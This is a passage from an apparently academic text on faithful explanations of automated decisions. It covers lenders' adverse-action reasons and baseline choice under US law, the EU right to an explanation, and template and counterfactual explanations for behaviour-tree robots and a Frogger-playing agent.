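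Doctors who want to know whether a recommendation is medically defensible may well be better off with Rex's kind of explanation than with a trace, because it is an argument they can assess as they would a colleague's. They need the reasoning the program actually followed if they want to predict what it will do with the next patient or find where it goes wrong. Presenting one kind of explanation as the other can mislead them, as when an argument like Rex's appears under the heading "why the system recommended this dose".

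## Reasons given to people refused credit

US lending law requires a lender that refuses an application to name the factors it actually used, even if there are better reasons for the refusal. An argument like Rex's would therefore not satisfy the law. Lenders usually name the factors in short standard phrases, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The phrases are written in advance, but a calculation, often run after the decision, chooses which ones an applicant receives.

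### The duty to give specific reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants who are refused credit to the reasons. The requirements in Regulation B (12 CFR 1002.9) apply when a lender takes "adverse action", which includes refusing an application, closing an account and declining to raise a credit limit. The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must be "specific" and include the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards.

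The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, says in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders are less likely to discriminate if they know they will have to explain a refusal, and that applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake in the lender's information. A notice has to report what the lender used if it is to deter discrimination, but it has to indicate what would have changed the outcome if it is to help someone get the next loan. The loan program that stopped at its income check could accurately report what it used without indicating what would have led to approval.

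The official commentary on this section, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, mainly serves the first purpose. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal factor even if it looks odd, so if the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the notice must include "age of automobile". But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so the notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

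Some lenders combine a score with a review by an employee. If the applicant fails on the score, the reasons must come from the scored factors. If the applicant passes but the employee then refuses credit, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed, even if the score used the same factors. If the score falls in a grey band between approval and refusal and the employee then refuses credit, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. To follow these rules, a lender has to record the stage at which an application failed, so the rules in effect require a trace.

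A lender may also refuse credit automatically because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, and must then disclose that fact. In Darwiche and Hirth's terms, the bankruptcy is a sufficient reason for the refusal, though perhaps not the only one, since the applicant might also have failed on the score.

### From a score to a phrase

A scorecard is a table that assigns points to facts about an applicant. For example, ten years without a missed payment might earn more points than two. The lender adds up the points and compares the total with a pass mark. To write the refusal notice, its software works out how far the applicant fell short on each factor and ranks the shortfalls. Each factor has a *reason code*, a short label linked to a stored phrase, and the software prints the phrases for the largest shortfalls.

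Lenders can take phrases from the sample forms in Appendix C of the CFPB's Regulation B. Four of the ten forms are for notifying people of adverse action, and the appendix includes a checklist of common reasons with a space for others. The checklist is illustrative, so a lender that used a factor not on it must change the list or write the factor in. Ticking the closest item does not meet the requirement. For example, a lender that counts references from banks but ignores those from finance companies should write "insufficient bank references", even though the form offers "insufficient credit references". If the lender used to count both kinds and never updated its stored phrase, the phrase is out of date, like Swartout's canned text.

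### One refusal, three leading reasons

A hypothetical lender scores applicants on payment history, card use (the share of their card limits they have borrowed) and income, and requires 100 points to approve credit. An applicant who earns 20 points for history, 15 for card use and 25 for income has a total of 60, so the lender refuses.

The program made the decision using only an addition and a comparison. It did not rank the factors, so its trace contains no leading reason for the notice to report. To find one, the lender has to choose a *baseline*, a set of points to compare with the applicant's. If the baseline for factor *i* is *bᵢ* and the applicant's points are *pᵢ*, the shortfall is *bᵢ* − *pᵢ*, and the leading reason is the factor with the largest shortfall.

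| Baseline (history, card use, income) | History shortfall | Card use shortfall | Income shortfall | Leading reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of barely approved applicants (30, 40, 30) | 10 | **25** | 5 | card use |
| Average of all applicants (45, 38, 32) | **25** | 23 | 7 | history |
| Maximum points (60, 45, 70) | 40 | 30 | **45** | income |

The same refusal has three different leading reasons, each calculated correctly, because the baselines differ. The first baseline is people who only just got a loan. Measured against them, the applicant's shortfalls add up to 40, the number of points the applicant was missing. The second is a typical applicant, who scores 115 on this card, so the shortfalls add up to 55.

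The third baseline measures how far the applicant fell below the maximum score on each factor and gives the largest shortfall as the main reason. This tends to select the factor with the most points available, and income accounts for 70 of the 175 points. Even the average applicant, who scores high enough for approval, falls 38 points short of the maximum on income, compared with 15 on history and 7 on card use. A lender using this baseline would therefore give "income" as the main reason to many people, regardless of what distinguished them from successful applicants.

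The commentary accepts the first two baselines and any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either. It does not mention the maximum-points baseline, which a lender could hardly defend as similar here, because it ranks income first while both accepted baselines rank it last. But the two accepted baselines also produce different leading reasons, and the lender may use either.

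Listing several reasons reduces the disagreement. If the notice includes all three factors, only their order depends on the baseline. If it lists only two, both accepted baselines give card use and history, while maximum points gives income and history. With a dozen factors on the scorecard and four reasons on the notice, the baseline could have more effect on which reasons the applicant reads.

### What the choice of baseline can hide

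The averages can change. Under the commentary, a lender may calculate them while developing the scorecard or while using it. Suppose the average for history among all applicants falls from 45 to 42. Our applicant's shortfall on history is now 22, which is less than the 23 for card use, so card use becomes the leading reason even though the applicant's points, the pass mark and the refusal have not changed.

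How a scorecard is divided into factors can also change the explanation without changing any decision, as can the order of checks in the loan program. If the original scorecard had split history into late payments and length of history, with shortfalls of 13 and 12 against the average applicant, card use would again have come first.

None of the baselines was designed to find what would have reversed the refusal. Our applicant scored 60 points and needed 100. Full marks for card use would have raised the total to only 90, while full marks for history would have raised it to 100 and full marks for income to 105. The comparison with barely approved applicants therefore puts card use first, even though it is the one factor that could not have secured the loan by itself. An applicant who reads "card use", pays off every card and reapplies will be refused again if nothing else has changed.

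Of the three baselines, that one still best explains what separated this applicant from a successful one, because it accounts for the 40 missing points and no others. But a reader will probably take the leading reason as advice. Using maximum points as the baseline would have pointed to income, which could have reversed the decision, but only if it had earned at least 65 of its 70 points, and few people could raise their income enough to follow that advice.

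Applicants can't detect any of this from the notice, which need not contain the points or the averages. An examiner with access to the scorecard can easily repeat the subtraction and catch a wrong result. A poorly chosen baseline is harder to catch because the subtraction is correct.

### Models that do not add up points

Both accepted methods rely on a separate score for each factor, which a more complex model may not provide. Under the earlier loan rule, for example, a guarantor makes up for too much debt but not for a low income, so a guarantor has no fixed point value from which to calculate a shortfall.

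Some lenders produce these reasons with post-hoc methods such as SHAP, which assigns every input an attribution relative to a baseline. The CFPB's Circular 2022-03 says that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately. A lender may not use a model for credit decisions if it can't give accurate reasons for them, and failing to understand the model is no defence.

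In an endnote to the circular, the CFPB notes that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". This amounts to requiring a test of faithfulness, but the CFPB did not specify one. An examiner can compare a notice with the points on a scorecard, but for a complex model, the lender has to decide what an accurate ranking of reasons would be before anyone can check whether the method produces it.

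### When a standard phrase is too broad

There is a good case for standard phrases. A lender's lawyers can review a fixed list before any applicant sees it. Two applicants with the same leading factor receive the same words, which makes unequal treatment easier to spot. Using stored phrases also avoids the invented causes that Herrewijnen and colleagues warn a language model can produce. Because the commentary lets lenders omit how and why a factor counted, they can give a reason such as "length of residence" without risking a false account of why it mattered. More detail would also reveal more of the scoring system to competitors and to people trying to game it.

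A phrase can be too broad to be accurate. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders against using the sample checklist when its reasons do not match the factors behind a decision. For example, a model might refuse an applicant because of their profession, and the lender might choose "insufficient projected income" on the grounds that profession affects future earnings. The CFPB thought this would probably break the rule, even if the lender sincerely believed the two were connected.

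Suppose two applicants have the same income and the same prospects of a raise, but the model approves one and refuses the other because of their professions. The refused applicant is told the reason is "insufficient projected income" and so finds better-paid work in the same profession, but the model may refuse them again. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, the stated reason is unsound because it replaces the factor the model used with the lender's theory of why that factor matters.

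A phrase can also be true and still tell the applicant too little. In the CFPB's second example, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of the kinds of shops the customer uses, and gives "purchasing history" as the reason. The phrase is sound because the model did use purchasing history, but it covers everything the customer has bought, so the customer would be unlikely to guess that the kind of shop mattered. The CFPB expected the lender to give details such as the type of shop or goods. The circular cites a 2008 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, another US consumer protection agency, which alleged that the lender CompuCredit had reduced credit limits partly because customers shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

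The CFPB reasoned that because a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor affected the decision, it is all the more important to identify the factor precisely. This seems right, and most of the lenders' case still holds. A lender can add "occupation" or "purchases at pawn shops" to its list, have its lawyers review the new phrases, and use them consistently. The longer list would need updating whenever the model changes, which could be considerable work for a model with hundreds of inputs. More precise phrases also increase the worry about revealing the scoring system, but a lender can't address it by giving vague reasons, because ECOA already requires specific ones.

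### What the circulars count for in 2026

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It gave general reasons: it now wanted to issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. The notice described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but there is no sign that the CFPB has reinstated either circular.

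The CFPB withdrew the circulars in a 2025 notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, points out in its summary of the notice that the CFPB did not dispute the content or conclusions of any of the withdrawn documents. America's Credit Unions, a trade body for lenders, stresses in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* that the documents were never regulations and did not carry the weight of law. The 2023 circular itself stated that it imposed no legal requirements. Withdrawing the circulars therefore did not remove any duty. Lenders must still comply with ECOA, Regulation B and the commentary, which require specific reasons that relate to the factors "actually considered or scored" and warn against ticking the closest item on the form.

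The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. The law firm Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes: the CFPB removed the provisions on disparate impact (practices that disadvantage a protected group without openly treating it differently), narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programmes run for profit. None of these concerns the duty to give reasons. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations sued over the amendments on 29 October 2026.

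In practice, the withdrawal changes who is likely to enforce the duty. The CFPB said in the withdrawal notice that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require, and that state authorities and other federal regulators have overlapping powers. A lender that relied on an unvalidated post-hoc method in 2026 would therefore face the same legal duty as in 2022, but with less guidance on how to meet it and less risk of action by the CFPB.

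From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will also have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct errors (*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, Crosman, 2026). This would help our applicant if the lender had recorded the wrong income. But the data alone would not show how many points each item earned or which shortfall was largest.

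### A European right to an explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar problem in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that the company relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although CK's credit score was good. CK therefore had a reason for suspicion that most refused applicants lack, and took the matter to the Austrian data protection authority.

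The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court held that this includes an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, as quoted by the data protection blog Datenschutz-Notizen. Like "actually considered or scored" in the US commentary, this requires the explanation to be faithful. The explanation must also enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, as the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), emphasises. Stating only "length of residence" may satisfy the US commentary, but it would give a European applicant little to challenge.

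In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court also held that a company does not meet its obligation by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process, because most people could not understand either. Lyu and colleagues' printout of a network's weights would fail for this reason, despite being perfectly faithful. Companies also can't refuse an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

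The Court suggested that a company could tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. Our applicant did not get this information from the US leading reason. A lender could report that full marks for history would have led to approval, but full marks for card use would not. Anyone with the scorecard could check both statements by changing the points and adding them up again.

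The lender would still have to choose which changes to report. Our applicant could also have reached 100 with 25 more points for card use and 15 more for history, or with 40 more for income. If the lender reported only the income change, the report would be accurate but would leave out the changes the applicant might find easiest. Unlike a leading reason, though, each option is a definite claim about what the scorecard would do, and it does not depend on other applicants' average scores.

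A US lender must give reasons, or notice of the right to them, whenever it refuses credit, whether a program or an employee made the decision. The European right in CK's case covers automated decisions, and because it is a right of access, the person has to ask for the explanation. That explanation could be much more informative, but a US applicant is more likely to receive some explanation without knowing to ask for one.

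## Robots that explain themselves from behaviour trees

A scorecard makes a decision with a single addition, but a robot in a workshop makes a long series of decisions, and a person working beside it may want the reason for any of them. Many robots and game characters are controlled by a *behaviour tree*, a tree of conditions and actions that a program runs from left to right. Because the tree is both the robot's control program and a readable outline of its task, it is an attractive source for template explanations.

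### How a behaviour tree runs

The program sends a signal called a *tick* to the root, the node at the top of the tree, and each node passes it down to its children. At the bottom of the tree, a *condition* node checks something, such as whether the gripper is holding a screw, and an *action* node carries out a command, such as moving the arm. A node that receives a tick returns one of three values to the node above it: success, failure, or running if it has not finished. A node that the tick never reaches has the value "invalid".

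The nodes higher up control where the tick goes. A *sequence* node ticks its children from left to right, stops at the first one that fails, and succeeds only if they all succeed. A *fallback* node also ticks its children from left to right, but it stops at the first one that succeeds, and it fails only if they all fail. Programmers use sequences for steps that are all necessary and fallbacks for alternatives. A *decorator* node has one child and modifies its result, for example by retrying the child up to three times.

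The small loan program, with its three checks, fits into a tree of six nodes:

- Sequence: decide the application
  - Condition: income is at least 30,000
  - Fallback: debt is acceptable
    - Condition: debt ratio is at most 0.4
    - Condition: there is a guarantor
  - Action: approve

If the income check fails, the sequence stops and returns failure, and the other four nodes remain invalid.

### Answering "why" with the node above

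*Building The Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees* (Han, Giger and colleagues, 2020) presents algorithms that use a behaviour tree to answer questions while the robot is running it. The main example is a robot that collects screws, gears and casings from different tables and puts them into a tray. The root of its tree is named "build a gearbox kit". Below it are subgoals such as "go pick screw", then steps, then individual actions, up to eight levels down.

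To answer "Why are you doing this?", the program climbs the tree from the running node. It skips decorators, nodes without a name and nodes with the same name as the running one, and stops at the first other node it reaches. It then puts the names of the two nodes into a sentence template, which produces answers such as "I look at chuck roughly in order to detect chuck" (a chuck is the clamp that holds a part in a machine). MYCIN's WHY command climbed its history tree in much the same way. Similar templates answer "What is your goal?" with the name of the root and "How do you achieve your goal?" with the names of the nodes below it.

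Han and colleagues also had to change how condition nodes work. In a game, a check is instantaneous, so a condition only succeeds or fails. A physical robot may need time to work out whether it can reach a screw, and someone may ask what it is doing in the meantime. They therefore let condition nodes return "running" as well.

The answer to "why" is faithful but incomplete. The current node did receive its tick through the node named in the answer, but the answer gives only the action's purpose and omits whatever had to succeed or fail first. In the screw-picking tree, a fallback node has the robot try to pick up the screw first and ask a human for help only if that fails. If someone asks the robot why it is requesting help, the climbing rule produces the answer that it is doing so to pick a screw. The rule misses the actual trigger, the failed attempt, because that is in the node to the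 left and the rule only moves up the tree.

A separate algorithm explains failures by searching the fallback and retry nodes above the current one, finding the condition or action that failed, and producing sentences such as "I could not go pick screw because check if grasped failed." In a behaviour tree, a condition returns failure whenever it is not met, so here the check worked properly and found that the gripper was not holding the screw. The sentence identifies the right node and reports its return value accurately, but a listener could easily think the check had malfunctioned because the wording comes from the tree's internal vocabulary, like the Digitalis Therapy Advisor's "degradable conditions".

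The explanations also depend on the names that programmers give to nodes. Reusing nodes is one of the main attractions of behaviour trees, and more than half of the nodes for placing a screw also appear in the subtree for picking one up. If a programmer copied a node and forgot to rename it, the robot would still work as intended, but its explanations would describe the wrong step. Canned text has the same weakness, though here it is limited to a few words per node.

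### A taxi that avoids a toll

Han and colleagues tried the same algorithms on a simulated taxi that crosses a small grid to collect a passenger. The shorter route passes through a toll. The taxi takes a detour of three extra moves because the simulation treats one toll as worse than three moves. When asked why it is moving right, the taxi answers, "I move right in order to navigate to passenger."

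This would be equally true of a taxi taking the toll road, so it does not explain the choice that would puzzle an onlooker. A better template could not fix this, because the toll does not appear in the tree. The researchers first computed the taxi's best moves with value iteration, which works out the long-run reward of acting from each position, and then generated the tree semi-automatically from the moves the taxi made. The tree records the choice but not the reason for it, much as the finished digitalis program no longer contained the facts about the heart that justified its code. If someone removed the toll, this tree would still send the taxi on the detour, whereas a freshly computed one would send it by the shorter route.

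Han and colleagues propose displaying the taxi's tree beside a tree of the route the person expected and highlighting the moves that differ. An onlooker would see where the two routes diverge but would still have to work out that the toll was the reason. The researchers tested their algorithms only on worked examples and left user studies for later.

### Telling people why a command failed

Thielstrom, Roque and colleagues, in *Generating Explanations of Action Failures in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, asked which parts of a failure a robot should mention. Their robot does not use a behaviour tree. It follows stored scripts for its actions, and when someone gives it a command it goes through a fixed series of checks, each with its own type of failure:

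1. *Action ignorance*: the robot has no script for the action.
2. *Obligation failure*: the person lacks the authority to order it.
3. *Condition failure*: something the script requires is not the case, for example because an obstacle is in the way.
4. *Execution failure*: the robot starts the action, but a step does not return the expected result.

Like the loan program, the robot stops at the first problem. Someone without clearance who asks for an unknown action will hear only that the robot does not know how to do it. If a colleague then teaches the robot that action, the person's next request will fail because they lack clearance. If the motors do not engage during execution, the robot records only that fact, so it cannot report whether the cause was a broken motor or a hazard in the room.

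Once it has a failure type, the robot fills one of four templates. Suppose it cannot prepare a product because the scale it needs is occupied:

- The first template gives the goal and the action that failed: "I cannot prepare the product because I cannot weigh the product."
- The second gives the goal and the reason: "I cannot prepare the product because the scale is occupied."
- The third gives the goal and the reason, and adds that preparing something requires weighing it.
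- The fourth spells out every link, from the goal to the weighing and from the weighing to the scale.

All four are true of the same failure, so they differ only in what they select from the record. Thielstrom and colleagues compared them in an online study with 100 participants, 25 for each template. Each participant watched four videos, one for each failure type, in which a robot was told to "prepare the product" and failed. They then chose from five possible remedies, such as clearing the scale or repairing the robot's vision sensors.

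People who heard the first template, the only one without a reason, chose the right remedy significantly less often than any other group. They also gave their explanations lower helpfulness ratings than people who heard either of the two longest templates. The short template with a reason led to significantly more correct choices than the one without, but the difference in rated helpfulness was not significant. The groups were small, so the lack of a significant difference in ratings may be due to chance, but it still illustrates why researchers should not rely on ratings alone to find out whether an explanation helps.

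Thielstrom and colleagues describe their explanations as an accurate representation of the robot's operation, in contrast to post-hoc interpretations of an opaque system. The design makes this plausible, but the study did not test it. The researchers filmed a robot moving and then stopping, and edited in a recording of the generated sentence, so there was no real failure to compare the explanation with.

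### Searching for what would have changed the decision

People who ask why a robot did something often have an alternative in mind, such as repeating an exercise instead of ending it. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) presents a system that answers questions of the form "why A and not B?" In the paper's example, a robot shows a person a series of symbols to memorise, the person gets it wrong, and the robot ends the task. The explanation gives a reason, that the user's frustration was at 0.8, and a testable claim, that the robot would have repeated the sequence had frustration been 0.7 or lower.

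To find such explanations, the system first converts the tree into a *causal model*, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each node of the tree contributes a variable E for whether it ran and a variable *r* for the value it returned. Action nodes also have a variable *d* for what they decided. The structure of the tree supplies most of the arrows. The leftmost child of a node runs whenever its parent does. Any other child *i* depends on its neighbour to the left, *j*:

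- under a sequence, E*ᵢ* is true only if *rⱼ* is success
- under a fallback, E*ᵢ* is true only if *rⱼ* is failure.

This adds the sideways dependence that the climbing rule leaves out. A programmer supplies the rest of the model by listing the facts that each bottom node reads and can change, and describing how facts about the world affect one another. In the memory exercise, for instance, the person's attention and confusion affect their engagement. Because facts change while the tree runs, the model has separate copies of each fact for different moments.

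The search then works as follows:

1. It restores every variable to its value at the moment in question, using a record saved while the robot was running.
2. It discards the variables that could not have influenced the event.
3. It changes one remaining variable, ignoring whatever normally determines it, and recalculates everything downstream. Where necessary, it runs a node's own code on the new values.
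4. If A turns into B, it saves that change as an explanation. It does this for every possible value of every variable, dividing continuous quantities into steps.
5. If no single change works, it tries pairs, then larger combinations up to a set limit. It returns all the explanations of the smallest size that works.

In the loan tree, the search can distinguish two applicants that the trace template could not, because it runs the checks that the original decision skipped. Both applicants have an income of 25,000. The first has a debt ratio of 0.3, and income is the only obstacle to approval. When a user asks why "approve" did not run, the search returns four explanations, one of which is that the income was below 30,000. The second has a debt ratio of 0.5 and no guarantor, and the search does not give income as an explanation. This requires the debt ratio to be in the saved record.

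The second applicant, however, gets an explanation that is correct within the model but of little use to anyone outside the lender's software team. The only single change that makes "approve" run is to set the return value of the debt-or-guarantor fallback node beside it from "invalid" to "success". The applicant therefore learns that "approve" did not run because that node returned "invalid". Love and colleagues expect people to ask follow-up questions, and here the applicant would ask why the node returned "invalid" instead of "success". No single change would make it succeed, so the search tries pairs of changes and finds twelve that would. Two of these pairs involve only facts about the applicant: income with debt ratio, and income with guarantor. These are the necessary reasons that Darwiche and Ji's method identifies. The other ten each include at least one internal value, such as the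 income check's return value, and someone has to filter them out.

### Target recovery

Love and colleagues tested their system by creating differences in behaviour whose cause they knew. They ran a tree from a default starting state, changed one variable, and ran it again. If the behaviour differed, they asked the system why, at the first difference, the robot had done the new thing and not the old one. The system passed if its explanations included the variable they had changed, the *target*. They call this test *target recovery*. It combines a counterfactual test with a planted reason.

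The first experiment used randomly generated trees with two, four or eight leaf nodes, in worlds with four, eight or twelve true-or-false facts. In 1,113 of 1,800 comparisons, the change made no difference to the behaviour. The system recovered the target in all of the other 687. It always took less than half a second.

The second set of tests used a simulated version of the memory exercise, with a tree of 33 nodes and a state of 26 variables. Converting the tree produced a causal model with 177 variables and 406 arrows. The default user had good attention, memory and reactions and no frustration. The researchers then set one of these four traits to its worst value at a time and ran each altered user 50 times. Behaviour changed in 196 of the 200 runs, and the system recovered the target in all 196.

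These perfect scores are to be expected if the causal model matches the simulation. The behaviour changed because of one variable, so setting that variable back must undo the first difference, and the search tries every single-variable change before any other. Love and colleagues wrote the causal model for the memory exercise to match the simulation's rules. The test therefore shows, across 687 varied cases, that the conversion from tree to model loses no connections and that the search works. This is worth establishing, but it does not show how the system would do with a model that someone had written for a real kitchen or clinic.

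The system also passes if the target appears anywhere in its answer. In the memory exercise, it returned an average of 9.71 explanations, and up to 37. For users with no memory, the average was 18.64. US regulators advise lenders that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, and 37 are unlikely to help a caregiver. Every explanation is correct according to the model, so the problem is choosing which ones to give. Love and colleagues suggest filters, such as favouring likely circumstances or things the person could change. A filter would make the answers more useful, but it could also remove the target, so the filtered system would need to be tested again.

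### Small language models with the same information

For comparison, Love and colleagues gave two language models the same job in the memory exercise. Their approach follows *A Generalizable Architecture for Explaining Robot Failures Using Behavior Trees* (Tagliamonte, Maccaline and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model answered questions from a text version of the tree and its current state. The prompt contained descriptions of the task, the tree and the causal relations, the full record of the run, and examples of correct explanations. One version called for a single reason and the other for several, each with its counterfactual.

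| Model and prompt | Target recovery rate | Share of reasons with a correct variable | Runs citing a variable that does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi4, one reason | 0.06 | 0.04 | 188 of 190 |
| phi4, several reasons | 0.20 | 0.22 | 161 of 195 |
| deepseek-r1:32b, one reason | 0.45 | 0.59 | 8 of 195 |
| deepseek-r1:32b, several reasons | 0.53 | 0.53 | 31 of 179 |

Comparing target recovery rates slightly disadvantages the models, because a model limited to one reason could give a valid one other than the target, while the search can return dozens. The share of reasons with a correct variable avoids this problem by counting any variable that the search also found, but the best result was still only 0.59. Even when a model picked a correct variable, it often gave the wrong value for it. Some of the non-existent variables had names close enough to real ones for a reader to understand, such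 as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement", but others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", corresponded to nothing in the robot.

Both models were small. Phi4 has 14 billion parameters (the numbers set by training) and the DeepSeek model has 32 billion. Each had to read the whole record and answer from a single prompt. The larger model did far better, and the leading models of late 2026 are much more capable than either, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. Love and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the work among several model calls might improve the results. They still expect invented content to persist, because other researchers have argued that it is inevitable in language models, but that argument does not show that it will remain common.

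The more lasting difference is in how we can tell whether an answer is right. The search returns a change only after making it in the causal model and observing the result. A language model can produce the same sentence without checking anything, so someone has to test its answer separately, most obviously by running the counterfactual.

### When the causal model is wrong

The structure of the tree is always known exactly, but people have to supply the rest of the causal model, and they can get it wrong. Love and colleagues consider what happens when a connection is missing. If an action changes a fact about the world but the programmer did not list that fact among the action's effects, the search will never consider the action as a cause of anything that follows from the fact. If the model omits the link from one fact to another, the search may still find the second fact as a reason but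 will miss the first one behind it. In both cases the remaining explanations look normal, and the user gets no sign that a true cause is missing.

A programmer who does not know what a node reads and changes can connect it to everything. This avoids leaving out a cause but makes the search much larger. Listing connections precisely makes the search faster but risks missing causes.

An incorrect rule could be worse than a missing one. If the model includes a rule that encouragement lowers frustration, but encouragement does nothing for this particular person, the search could falsely report that the robot would have continued if it had encouraged the person earlier. For the robot's own decisions, the search can run the node's actual code, so an explanation such as "it would have continued at a frustration level of 0.7" is more reliable. Even then, 0.8 is the robot's estimate of the person's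 frustration. If a real robot misread a calm person as frustrated, the explanation would accurately describe how it made its decision but would still be wrong about the person.

Love and colleagues consider their biggest limitation to be assuming that the same state always leads to the same result. In the simulation, they fixed the random noise in advance so that a rerun would match the original run. A real gripper may drop a screw on one attempt and hold it on the next, so a single rerun cannot establish what would have happened.

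### Which explanations people prefer

A group at the University of Massachusetts Lowell that includes several of the people behind the first behaviour-tree explanations tested such explanations on users. LeMasurier (2024) compared a robot that explains failures after they occur with one that monitors its assumptions during the task and warns of failures in advance. People rated the advance warnings as more understandable and more timely, so the timing of a template explanation can matter as well as its content.

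*Templated vs. Generative*, a later user study by the same group (LeMasurier, Tagliamonte and colleagues, 2024), compared templated explanations of robot failures with ones generated by a language model. According to the summary by Love and colleagues, people found the generated explanations less understandable and less trustworthy. This counts against the assumption that people will prefer fluent prose to stiff fixed sentences. But the ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness, and a newer model might well write clearer explanations.

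Learned explanations can be about as useful as hand-scripted ones. In the experiment in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), people diagnosed a robot's failures and chose solutions about equally well with either kind, although each group had only 12 to 15 people.

A language model can also be used only to word the explanation. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of concepts with logical rules for reasoning about them. A robot and a human inspect the cases of computer drives together, and the robot records each execution of the task as a plan with a cost, a duration and a number of steps. The rules compare plans and label each one typical or atypical. A program then retrieves the relevant facts as a long, repetitive narrative, and a language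 model rewrites it as a short explanation. Users can ask for a shorter or clearer version.

A plan is typical only if its cost, duration and number of steps are all typical. A value counts as typical if it falls within the narrowest range that covers a chosen share of past plans. Suppose ten plans took 40, 41, 42, 43, 44, 45, 46, 47, 60 and 62 seconds. With a share of 80%, the range must cover eight plans, so it runs from 40 to 47 and the 60-second plan is atypical. With 90%, it must cover nine, so it runs from 40 to 60 and that plan's duration becomes typical. The label depends on a setting that a listener never hears about, much as a lender's leading reason depends on the baseline. The word "cost" can also mislead, because in this experiment it reflected how much human intervention a plan needed, but a listener who hears that one plan was "more expensive" will probably think of money.

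Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues found that the rewritten explanations were shorter and easier to read than the original narratives and preserved their meaning. They measured meaning by *semantic similarity*, a score for how closely two texts match in content. This score is a reasonable check on whether the model kept to the subject but a weak check on individual facts. If the model wrote that the current plan was cheaper than the previous one when it was more expensive, most of the content would still match and the score could remain high. A stricter test could extract each comparison from the rewritten text and check it against the ontology, which records the facts explicitly.

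## A game-playing agent trained to talk like its players

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues used a language model to reword their robot's explanations, but the facts still came from the ontology. An earlier group, based mainly at the Georgia Institute of Technology, trained a network to produce both the content and the wording of explanations, using examples of what people say. Their agent played *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then jumps from log to log across a river.

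The agent learned the game by *Q-learning*. It kept a table estimating the long-run reward of every move in every situation, and it adjusted the estimates as it played. Once trained, it looked up its situation and made the move with the highest estimate. A faithful explanation of a move to the right could therefore be that "right" had the highest estimate. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, wanted explanations for people who would learn nothing from that explanation.

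### From players' speech to the agent's sentences

The researchers asked 12 people to think aloud while playing and to match their transcribed remarks to their moves, which produced 225 pairs. They used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates a player-like sentence from the board before a move, the move and the board afterwards. They then trained an *encoder-decoder* network, a type used for machine translation, to produce the grammar's sentence from the same inputs. The encoder converts the input into a list of numbers, and the decoder turns that list into words one at a time.

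On new examples, the network's sentence matched the right grammar rule 69% to 80% of the time, depending on how crowded the map was. Always choosing the most common rule would have been right at most 20% of the time. These figures measure agreement with the grammar, and so with what players tend to say, but they don't measure agreement with the agent's table. The network also received the board after the move, which the agent could not have seen when it chose.

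For the second version, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues dropped the grammar and trained the network on people's own words (*Automated Rationale Generation*, 2019). Sixty people played the game, which paused for ten seconds after each move and switched on their microphones so that they could explain the move. Speech-recognition software transcribed what they said, and the players could correct the text. This produced over 2,000 explanations. The network's input was the board, written as a sequence of symbols, along with the frog's position, latest move and remaining lives.

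Neither version was trained on the numbers in the agent's table. The network learned what players say when a frog on a particular board moves right. It would produce the same sentence for any agent that moved right there, including one that chose its moves at random. The researchers describe the method as translating the agent's "internal state", but this state describes the game and doesn't include the values that decided the move. They consider it an advantage that the method works with any type of agent.

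One generated explanation ends with a plan to "jump off if the law goes to the right of the screen". "Law" is presumably a speech-recognition error for "log". If so, the network learned the error from players' transcripts, and the word does not reflect anything the agent computed.

### Three robots making the same moves

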